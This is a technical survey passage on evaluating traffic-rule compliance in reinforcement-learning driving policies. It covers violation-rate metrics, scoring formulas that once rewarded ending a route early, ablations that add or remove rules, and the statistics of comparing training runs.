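| Measure | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | 5 of 1,000 steps | 0.5% |
| Per active frame | 5 of 10 frames | 50% |
| Per trip | 1 of 1 trip | 100% |

The per-step rate, which divides violations by all steps, makes rules that seldom apply look easy to follow. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) use this rate in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* and point out that a rarely applicable rule scores high almost automatically. Their planner scored 98.8% on stop signs although nothing in its objective covered them. They therefore compare planners only on the same scenes, where each rule applies about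 equally often for every planner.

Counting only active frames solves this problem, but the policy's own driving affects which frames are active. Say a car follows other cars for 1,000 frames and is too close in 50 of them, a violation rate of 5%. After more training, it changes lanes to avoid most traffic, follows other cars for only 200 frames and is too close in 20. The violation rate doubles to 10%, even though the number of violations falls by more than half.

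Per-trip violation rates depend on the length of the trip. If a car has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, independent of the other steps, it completes 90.5% of 100-step trips without a violation, but only 36.8% of 1,000-step trips. A policy that gets stuck early can therefore have a lower per-trip violation rate than one that reaches its destination.

### When the car hardly moves

The table compares three policies over 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each. When a car moves, it travels at 15 m/s and breaks a rule on 2% of steps.

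| Policy | Distance | Violating steps | Rate per step | Violating steps per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives throughout | 1,500 m | 20 | 2% | 13.3 |
| Waits for 900 steps, then drives | 150 m | 2 | 0.2% | 13.3 |
| Never moves | 0 m | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

Waiting cuts the violation rate per step by a factor of ten without making the driving any safer. The rate per kilometre shows this, but it is undefined for a car that never moves, so the team also needs to report how far the car travels under each policy.

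Some benchmarks combine progress and violations in one score, which can reward stopping early. In the CARLA simulator's public competition, each violation used to multiply the score by a number below 1. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that this encouraged entrants to end a route early. Suppose a car commits one violation per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, and each multiplies its score by 0.8. Finishing the route earns 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 points, while stopping after 4 kilometres earns 40 × 0.8⁴, or 16.4.

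CARLA confirmed that entrants had discovered this strategy, and it changed the formula in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score is now the percentage of the route completed, divided by 1 plus a weighted count of violations. With a weight of 0.25, which applies to running a stop sign, the same car earns 20 points if it stops after 4 kilometres and 28.6 if it finishes.

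*TrafficSignBench* (2026) gives credit for obeying a sign only if the car also reaches its destination. If a car gets stuck halfway through a turn, nobody can tell whether it would have obeyed the sign. This combined score is useful alongside separate figures for violations and progress, but it can't replace them, because either more violations or less progress could lower it.

### Lower cost or less driving?

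In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined whether policies with lower cost still make progress. They added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to PPO with a multiplier. During training, CLIP compared images of the scene with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. The "safe" scores added a small bonus to the reward, and the "dangerous" scores entered the multiplier update. All versions had one cost, limited to 25 per episode, so the study doesn't test the effect of changing the number of rules.

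Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for a million steps on the driving simulator MetaDrive and tested it there on 50 episodes. They called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP (%) | Catastrophes with CLIP (%) | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0 | 32.7 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
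| Medium | 5 | 26.0 | 28.0 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6 | 19.4 | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The improvement on Hard came partly from episodes in which the car seems to have done very little. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. These episodes can't be catastrophes, and excluding them halves the gap in catastrophe rate from 12 points to 6 (about 27% with CLIP and 33% without).

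The link between cost and movement was clearer on a simulated race track with 200 barriers and seven stages. Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 test episodes with policies from six methods, and no car completed a stage. Across the methods, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98. PPO without a constraint travelled farthest, 5.7 units on average, and had a cost of 342. The main CLIP version travelled 2.3 units and had a cost of 16.

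Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this track largely reflects less movement and doesn't show that control is safer. Distance doesn't fully explain the differences in cost, since four of the methods travelled about equally far but differed in cost by a factor of 2.5. Dividing cost by distance wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the barriers are much denser near the ends of the stages and a car that stops early may never reach the hardest parts.

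CLIP's scores also didn't rise in the 40 steps before a collision on the track, so they gave no advance warning. The "dangerous" scores had almost no effect on the multiplier in any experiment, so they can't explain the improvement on Hard.

### A fair comparison

To measure the effect of adding rules, a team should train policies on different lists of rules but test them all on the full list. Otherwise it would miss side effects, such as a car impeding traffic more often after it learns to keep a safe gap. Hajieghrary and colleagues score their planner on 25 rules, 12 of which have no term in its objective. Dagda and colleagues trained one model on all three of their rules and three others with one rule left out, then tested each model on all three rules. However, they tested the models on recorded frames, so they couldn't measure progress along a route.

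The measure of progress must exclude the rules' penalties and bonuses, because otherwise adding a rule would change it directly. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's race-track experiments, the CLIP bonus made up 63.6 of the 63.9 points of return recorded in training. Distance travelled and the share of trips completed avoid this problem.

Adding rules can also change the total penalty. If each rule has a weight of 3, going from three rules to ten raises the total weight from 9 to 30, so violations might fall just because penalties now count for more relative to progress. Keeping the total at 9 would lower the weight of the original rules, as averaging does. A useful control is to train on the original three rules with a weight of 10 each. The total is again 30, so comparing this control with the ten-rule version shows the effect of spreading the same total over more rules.

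If each rule has its own violation limit, adding rules raises the total violation allowed. Three rules with limits of 0.02 allow a total of 0.06, while ten allow 0.2. Keeping the total at 0.06 with ten rules would mean tightening each limit to 0.006, which changes the old rules as well as adding new ones. The simplest approach is to keep the old limits when adding a rule and test tighter limits in separate runs.

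Hajieghrary and colleagues used a control of this kind to study priorities. Their planner sorts its rules into four ranks with very different penalty weights. On 150 recorded traffic scenes, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the human drivers. With equal weights, the gap grew to 0.91 points. Equalizing the weights had also lowered them for the top two ranks, so the researchers then raised every weight to the top rank's original level. The gap was still 1.03 points, so the lower weights alone don't explain the loss.

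Other training settings have to stay the same too. On the race track, the main CLIP version had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with matching settings and 18.3% for one with different settings. CLIP therefore appears to harm when compared with the first baseline and to help when compared with the second.

Training runs with identical settings still differ because of their random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated their MetaDrive training with CLIP, the catastrophe rates changed by 7 to 8 points. Testing each policy on more trips doesn't remove this variation, so a team measuring a rule's effect has to train more policies. Three runs per version are hardly enough. There are only 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so a one-sided permutation test, which compares the observed split with all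 the others, can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. With five runs per version, there are 252 ways, and the minimum is about 0.004.

Testing more rules also produces more false alarms. If a new rule has no effect and the team tests ten rules separately at the 5% level, the team has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent change, assuming the tests are independent. With 25 rules, the chance is 72%. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore use a statistical correction for testing many rules at once.

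### Which lists to train on

The team also has to decide which lists of rules to compare.

| Design | Lists for $K$ rules | Lists for ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, and each list with one rule left out | $K+1$ | 11 |
| Rules added one at a time in a fixed order | $K+1$ | 11 |
| Full list, and each list with one or two rules left out | $1 + K + K(K-1)/2$ | 56 |
| Every possible list | $2^K$ | 1,024 |

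Each list needs several training runs. Tetteh and Fleming's runs on MetaDrive Hard without CLIP took 4.7 hours on average, each on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten runs per list would take one processor about three weeks for 11 lists and about five and a half years for 1,024 lists.

Leaving out one rule shows whether a team with the full list could drop that rule. But it can miss the effect of rules that prevent the same violations. In the example with four driving styles, a car trained on the speeding and gap rules speeds at a rate of 0.1. Leaving out either rule doesn't change the rate, so each appears useless against speeding, but leaving out both raises it to 1. Removing rules in pairs would reveal this overlap.

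Adding rules one at a time shows how violations and performance change as the list grows from empty to full, but each rule's apparent effect depends on the order in which the rules are added, as it did for the speeding and gap rules. Training with every combination of rules avoids this problem but is practical only for short lists.

### Averaging over orders

A *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages a rule's effect over every order in which the team could add the rules. If $V(S)$ is the violation rate after training on the list $S$, the reduction credited to rule $k$ is

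$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[V(S_k) - V(S_k \cup \{k\})\big],$$

where $S_k$ contains the rules that come before $k$ in that order. With two rules there are only two orders:

| Order | Cut in speeding: speeding rule | Cut in speeding: gap rule | Lost progress: speeding rule | Lost progress: gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding rule first | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gap rule first | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 |
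| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Each rule gets credit for half of the 0.9 cut in speeding, and the gap rule gets credit for three quarters of the lost progress. The credits always add up to the total change between having no rules and having all of them. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, note that only Shapley values satisfy a particular set of conditions for fair credit. They use Shapley values to measure how much each feature an agent observes affects its behaviour, but the same calculation works for rules.

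An exact calculation requires results for all $2^K$ lists. A team can instead estimate the average from a random sample of orders, as *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does when it divides credit among cooperating agents. With ten rules, every order shares the empty list and the full one, and each sampled order adds at most nine others. Twenty orders therefore need at most 182 lists instead of 1,024.

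Two rules can receive equal credit for opposite reasons. The speeding and gap rules share the credit because either one alone is enough to cut speeding. In the earlier example with three routes, the school-zone and noise rules share it because neither reduces total violations without the other. A team could drop the speeding rule in the first example without increasing speeding, but it would need both rules in the second. It should therefore report each rule's effect in each order as well as the average.

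## Driving experiments that add or remove rules

Most experiments that train driving policies on formal traffic rules compare a full list of rules with no rules, and a few leave out one rule at a time. The lists usually contain only three rules, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of going from three rules to ten. They do show how much a single rule can matter and how its effect compares with that of other training choices.

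### From no rules to three

Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained policies on three German motorway rules: keep a safe gap, don't brake hard without a reason, and obey the speed limits. They divided recordings of real traffic into 2,000 scenes of 40 seconds. In each scene, the policy replaced one recorded driver and had to reach that driver's final position while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. A time step in which the car broke one or more of the rules counted as one violation, so all three rules shared a single constraint.

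The policies' overall compliance in the test scenes was 0% without the constraint and 89% to 91% with it, which was higher than the recorded drivers' compliance. The reward covered only reaching the goal, running out of time, collisions and leaving the road, so it did not penalize the unconstrained policies for exceeding a speed limit.

Every constrained policy had all three rules, so the experiment can't separate the effects of individual rules, but it does show how much the training algorithm matters when the rules stay the same. Policies trained with Wang and colleagues' algorithm reached the goal in about 91% of test scenes. Another algorithm achieved the same overall compliance of 91%, but its policies reached the goal in 81% or 47% of scenes, depending on how cautious the developers made them. The more cautious version left the road in 46% of scenes.

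The goal-reaching results don't include the unconstrained policies, so how much the rules reduced performance is unknown. Each version also had only two training runs. When the researchers set the limit to zero, so that the car was never allowed to break a rule, training did not converge.

### Removing LTL rules in CARLA

Zhang and colleagues used a longer list of seven kinds of constraint: collisions, leaving the road ("off-track"), crossing lane lines, wrong heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering. They removed three of these one at a time and trained each version three times in one CARLA town, for 100,000 steps per run. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covered.

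| Constraints in training | Collision rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| Full set, strict limit (0.02) | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| Full set, relaxed limit (0.1) | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Full set without the collision rule | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.009 ± 0.003 |
| Full set without the off-track rule | 0.275 ± 0.129 | 0.032 ± 0.044 |
| Full set without the lane rule | 0.207 ± 0.046 | 0.024 ± 0.009 |
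| Collision rule only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

With the strict full set of rules, the collision rate was 45% lower than with the unconstrained policies. But if the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, a 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.37 lower to 0.14 higher, so the rules may have prevented many collisions or none. Detecting a true difference of this size in four experiments out of five would take about 15 runs per version.

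The strict full set does better than the unconstrained policies on collision rate, which Zhang and colleagues define as collisions divided by steps, but worse on collision count, with 154 collisions against 8. With an average episode of 4,030 steps, 8 collisions would give a rate of 0.002, not the reported 0.262. The counts and the rates must therefore cover different periods or use different definitions.

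Unexpectedly, the collision rate was highest without the off-track rule. Without the collision rule, it was 0.159, between the rates of the two full sets. The collision rule might be redundant in practice, because a car that stays on the road and in its lane avoids many obstacles. However, chance could also have produced this order, because with spreads of around 0.1, two averages of three runs typically differ by nearly 0.1 even if the underlying rate is the same.

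The results don't include off-track or lane-crossing rates for each version, so there is no way to tell whether removing those two rules led to more of these violations. If the rules shared a fixed budget, removing one would also have allowed more violations of the others.

Route completion gives clearer results, at least for the relaxed full set, which reached 0.236 compared with 0.013 for the unconstrained policies. The spread is too small to explain this gap. All three versions with a missing rule reached 0.03 or less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that balanced driving needs several LTL constraints together, but this depends on which full set is the baseline, and they don't state which limit the reduced versions used. Compared with the strict full set, which reached 0.077 ± 0.107, the lower completion of all three reduced versions could be due to chance.

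Extra constraints can't raise the best possible return, so the unconstrained policies, which covered about 1% of the route, were probably far from the best available. The full set of constraints seems to have made a better policy easier to find. The penalties may not be the reason, because the relaxed version's multiplier had fallen to 0.00 (rounded) by the end of training. The penalties could have helped earlier, or the policy could have benefited from the monitor states in its input.

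### Changing the limit instead of the list

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit. Together with the two full sets, these runs cover five limits:

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.229 ± 0.153 | 0.033 ± 0.035 |
| 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| 0.05 | 0.273 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 ± 0.130 | 0.045 ± 0.059 |

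The collision rate varied by 0.25 across these limits, about twice as much as across the three versions with a missing rule (0.12). Changing how fast the multiplier adjusts changed the rate by 0.08. The choice of limit may therefore matter more than the presence of any one rule, but the evidence for this is also weak. Even the largest difference, between 0.143 and 0.395, falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level in a t-test, and it is the largest of ten possible comparisons.

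With well-trained policies, performance should never fall as the limit loosens, but here route completion rises, falls, rises and falls again. Either the training runs ended far from the best policies or other settings changed between the rows. Under the strict limit, the full set of rules gave an average cost of 0.25, more than twelve times the 0.02 allowed. Under the relaxed limit, the cost was 0.08, which was within the limit.

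Zhang and colleagues report 22 constrained versions of their method in CARLA. These versions have an average collision rate of 0.244, only slightly below the 0.262 without constraints. The strict full set has the lowest rate of the 22, but the lowest of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is. Some versions had deliberately loose limits, so the average doesn't estimate what good settings can achieve. It does mean that adding constraints didn't reliably reduce collisions in this experiment.

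A single loose constraint on collisions, with no temporal rules, gave the highest average route completion, 0.269, but its spread of 0.297 was larger than that average. Three runs that complete 5%, 15% and 61% of the route, for example, would have about this average and spread. The relaxed full set did almost as well on average and was much more consistent, which is an advantage for a team that can do only a few runs. The strict full set was not consistent, so the longer list of rules alone doesn't explain the difference in consistency. With other settings, the collision-only version completed between 3% and 16% of the route, still with only one rule.

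### Three rules from The Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues ran a cleaner test of leaving out one rule. They trained a vision-language-action model, a network that receives a camera image, the car's speed and other readings, and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver from about 20,000 CARLA images. Reinforcement learning then refined it with three checks based on *The Highway Code*:

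- Rule 125 requires a speed that suits the road, the weather, the visibility and nearby road users. The check uses the lowest of the four corresponding limits.
- Rule 126 requires a safe following distance, which the check lengthens for conditions such as a wet road.
- Rule H requires the car to give way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations. The car passes the check if it starts to slow down.

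The checks use first-order logic instead of temporal logic. Software predicts where a candidate action would put the car a moment later and tests that state against the rules, so the checks don't require a record of earlier events. A second vision-language model identifies what is in the scene from the image. If it misses a pedestrian, Rule H doesn't apply, and the software records no violation.

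For each image, the algorithm compares four candidate actions. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. Its reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for the share satisfied, minus a penalty for differing from the automated driver's action. Dagda and colleagues trained each version three times from the same starting model, then tested it on about 3,600 images.

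| Rules in the reward | Rule H violations (%) | Rule 125 violations (%) | Rule 126 violations (%) | Throttle error (%) | Steering error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 5.9 ± 0.3 | 19.29 | 6.50 |
| Without Rule H | 6.1 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 5.5 ± 0.2 | 21.04 | 5.67 |
| Without Rule 125 (speed) | 5.4 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 5.7 ± 0.2 | 21.54 | 6.75 |
| Without Rule 126 (distance) | 4.4 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 8.0 ± 0.4 | 20.61 | 6.98 |

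Adding the third rule to any two lowered the sum of the three violation rates, from between 11.3 and 12.5 percentage points to 6.0. These differences are many times larger than the spread between runs, unlike the differences in the CARLA experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes, with little transfer between rules. The results for Rule 126 fit this conclusion, since following-distance violations rise clearly only when that rule is missing. The results for Rule H do not fit it, because violations of Rule H rose even when that rule was still in the reward. Removing the speed rule raised them from 0.0% to 5.4%, almost as much as removing Rule H itself, and removing the distance rule raised them to 4.4%.

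Without the speed rule, speeding rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A team that judged the rule by its effect on speeding alone would drop it as redundant, and the car would then fail to slow down for pedestrians and cyclists much more often.

The averaging in the reward can't explain this result, because it should have had the opposite effect. In a scene where all three rules apply, each counts for a third. Without the speed rule, Rule H counts for half, so the car should learn to give way more reliably. A more likely explanation is that braking helps the car comply with all three rules. The speed rule lowers its limit when other road users are near, so it encourages braking in many of the scenes where Rule H applies. The distance rule also rewards slowing down. With both in the reward, the model may learn to brake more readily. Dagda and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

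It is harder to tell how much training on the other two rules helps the car give way. Before reinforcement learning, the model broke Rule H in every image where it applied. After training without Rule H, the violation rate was 6.1%, which suggests that the other rules, or the imitation penalty, had prevented most violations. But the two figures may have different denominators. By the scoring formula, the model trained on all three rules broke the distance rule in about 10% of the images where it applied, while the table above gives 5.9%. If the table divides by all test images, the 6.1% could include a large share of the images in which the car had to give way. The table's rows are still comparable, because all four versions were tested on the same images.

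The experiment covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three rules. It has no version with a single rule, and none with reinforcement learning and the imitation penalty but no rules. Without that last version, it is unclear how much of the improvement over the starting model came from the rules. Throttle errors fell from 47% to 19% during reinforcement learning, which Dagda and colleagues take as a sign that compliance didn't reduce performance. But the reward directly penalised these errors, so they would probably have fallen even without rules.

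### More braking and no destination

Better compliance in the Highway Code experiment came with more braking. Dagda and colleagues compared three training algorithms, all with the full list of rules. With two of them, the car braked in about 30% of straight-driving cases and accelerated in about 10%. With the third, Dr. GRPO, which they also used for the table above, it braked in 38.7% and accelerated in 4%. Only Dr. GRPO eliminated violations of Rule H; with the other two, compliance was roughly 86% to 90% in scenes with pedestrians.

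The rules require some of this extra braking. The reward doesn't measure whether the car completes its trip, and only the imitation penalty discourages unnecessary braking. The full list had the lowest throttle error of the four versions, so adding the third rule didn't make the car's speed control less like the automated driver's. But a test on recorded images can't show whether early braking would make the car late or hold up the traffic behind it.

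The automated driver was an imperfect example. After learning from it, the car met the speed rule in only 43.6% of icy scenes, compared with at least 98% of scenes in the other conditions tested. Reinforcement learning with the rules raised the figure for icy scenes to 100%. The overall speeding rate in the table could hide a problem like this. The small increase from 0.1% to 0.2% after removing the speed rule could consist entirely of speeding on ice.

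### Reward terms that resemble rules

Two other driving experiments added or removed parts of the reward. These parts only loosely resemble traffic rules, and none uses temporal logic, but the experiments still show what happens when a policy has to satisfy several requirements at once.

In *CAR-VLA*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a driving model on NAVSIM. Their reward was mainly an earlier form of NAVSIM's product score, which has pass-or-fail scores only for collisions and the drivable area, and softer scores for progress, time to collision and comfort. They then added a geometry term, which scores where the planned trajectory ends, and a reasoning term, which scores the model's written analysis of the scene. The table gives results on a newer version of the benchmark that also covers driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping.

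| Reward | Overall score | Progress | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Safe time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 88.5 | 86.3 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Driving score | 87.2 | 93.5 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| + geometry | 89.7 | 88.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| + reasoning | 90.3 | 89.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.9 |

Training on the driving score alone made the car faster but less safe, even though that score penalises collisions and leaving the road. Under the score's formula, the gain in progress almost exactly offsets the extra failures, with the averages in the table giving about 89.0 before training and 88.9 after. Lane keeping, which the score didn't cover, also fell, from 97.4 to 96.2.

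The geometry term reversed most of this. Progress fell from 93.5 to 88.2, but all three safety measures improved and the overall score rose by 2.5 points. The term doesn't refer to collisions or road edges. It probably helped by restricting where the trajectory can end, which limits how far the model can optimize for progress. The reasoning term added another 0.6 points without reducing progress. Chen and colleagues added the terms in only one order, and they don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the 0.6-point gain could be noise.

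*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed penalties one at a time. The driving policy first learned from 2,000 hours of human driving. It then practised in photorealistic reconstructions of 3,968 risky scenes in dense traffic, while still learning from the human recordings. The reward had four penalties: hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far from the human driver's direction. The table shows results in 337 new scenes. Jerk is how quickly the car's acceleration changes.

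| Penalties in the reward | Collision ratio | Deviation ratio | Forward jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving road users only | 0.172 | 0.092 | 4.211 |
| All but moving road users | 0.238 | 0.090 | 3.937 |
| All but fixed objects | 0.146 | 0.060 | 3.729 |
| All but position | 0.151 | 0.069 | 3.938 |
| All but heading | 0.166 | 0.048 | 3.334 |
| All four | 0.089 | 0.063 | 4.495 |

The full set had by far the fewest collisions. If the ratios are shares of the 337 scenes, it had collisions in 30, compared with 49 to 80 for the others. The returns also didn't diminish as penalties were added. Adding two more penalties to the one for moving road users lowered the collision ratio only from 0.172 to between 0.146 and 0.166, while adding the last one as well lowered it to 0.089.

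Some of these effects cross from one kind of behaviour to another. In this design, the penalty for hitting moving road users trains the car's choice of speed, and the other three train its steering. Removing the heading penalty, however, almost doubled collisions with moving road users, from 0.080 to 0.157. Speed and steering share most of one network, so steering penalties could influence speed indirectly. The result could also be chance, because Gao and colleagues give one figure per version, and removing any one of the three steering penalties raised the collision ratio by only 6 to 8 percentage points. Catastrophe rates changed by about as much when Tetteh and Fleming repeated their MetaDrive training with identical settings.

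The full set wasn't best on every measure. It had the highest forward jerk of the six versions, and the car deviated less often without the heading penalty. None of the nine measures covers progress. The position penalty uses the closest point on the human driver's path, so a car that stops on that path counts as not deviating. A stopped car can still be hit, because the other vehicles replay recorded movements.

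As in the CARLA experiment, other training choices affected the results about as much as the list of penalties did. Training alternated four steps of reinforcement learning with one step of imitation. With all four penalties in place, other ratios that included reinforcement learning raised the collision ratio to between 0.125 and 0.143, nearly as much as removing one of the steering penalties did. Imitation alone raised it to 0.229.

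How each penalty influenced the policy mattered even more. Gao and colleagues added a direct hint to the training update for every penalty. For example, after a collision with something ahead, the hint made slower actions more likely. With all four penalties but no hints, the collision ratio was 0.249, slightly worse than imitation alone and almost three times as high as in the best version, which used the same penalties.

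### Rules in the reward compared with a filter

Two experiments suggest that filtering out unsafe actions can prevent more violations than putting the same rules in the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used one safe-distance rule in both ways. Its reward machine rewards speed only while the car keeps a safe distance, from the car ahead when it stays in its lane and from four surrounding cars when it changes lanes. A separate filter replaces any action that fails the safe-distance check.

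In a two-lane test where other drivers sometimes forced their way into the car's lane, Yan and colleagues' full system avoided collisions in 92.9% of episodes, compared with 87.1% without the reward machine and 38.8% without the component that replaces unsafe actions. Removing the reward machine also cut the average test reward from 155 to 70, but the test reward for motorway driving includes points for keeping a safe distance, so it doesn't measure performance separately from safety. Because the experiments removed whole components, they show the effect of the components that implement the rule, but not the effect of adding more rules.

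In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) trained ships to avoid collisions under formalised maritime rules. Ships trained with information about the rules but no enforcement still collided and frequently broke the rules after training. Ships that could choose only compliant actions never broke a rule or collided, and they still reached their goals at a high rate.

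### How few rules researchers have tested

Researchers have trained driving policies on very few formal rules at once. In the table, "all but one" means the team retrained the policy after removing one rule.

| Study | Formal rules | Lists in training |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1, applied to up to four cars | None, all |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | None, all |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 | One rule at a time |
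| Bogdoll and colleagues | 3 | All |
| Dagda and colleagues | 3 | All, all but one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 kinds | None, all, all but one (for three rules), collisions only |

None of these studies trained a policy on three rules and then on ten. Planners have handled longer lists of rules, such as the twelve ranked rules of Halder and colleagues, but planners don't have to learn the rules.

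Training lists are shorter than the available collections of rules partly because researchers choose rules that suit their method. Huang and colleagues started from seven motorway rules that earlier work had written in STL. They kept two, simplified one of these because their recordings lacked the necessary road details, and wrote a third. They left out the speed limit, and also the rule against unnecessary braking because an ordinary planner can already obey it by comparing trajectories. This makes sense for demonstrating a new method, but it selects the rules where learning can help most. A longer list would include more rules that are easy to obey, so the average effect of each rule would probably be smaller.

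Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. One of Zhang and colleagues' CARLA runs took about 43 minutes, and the rules added less than 1% to the training time. At that speed, one machine could complete 15 runs with a full list of ten rules, and 15 more with each rule left out in turn, in about five days. But their best constrained policies covered only about a quarter of the route, so a useful experiment would need much longer runs.
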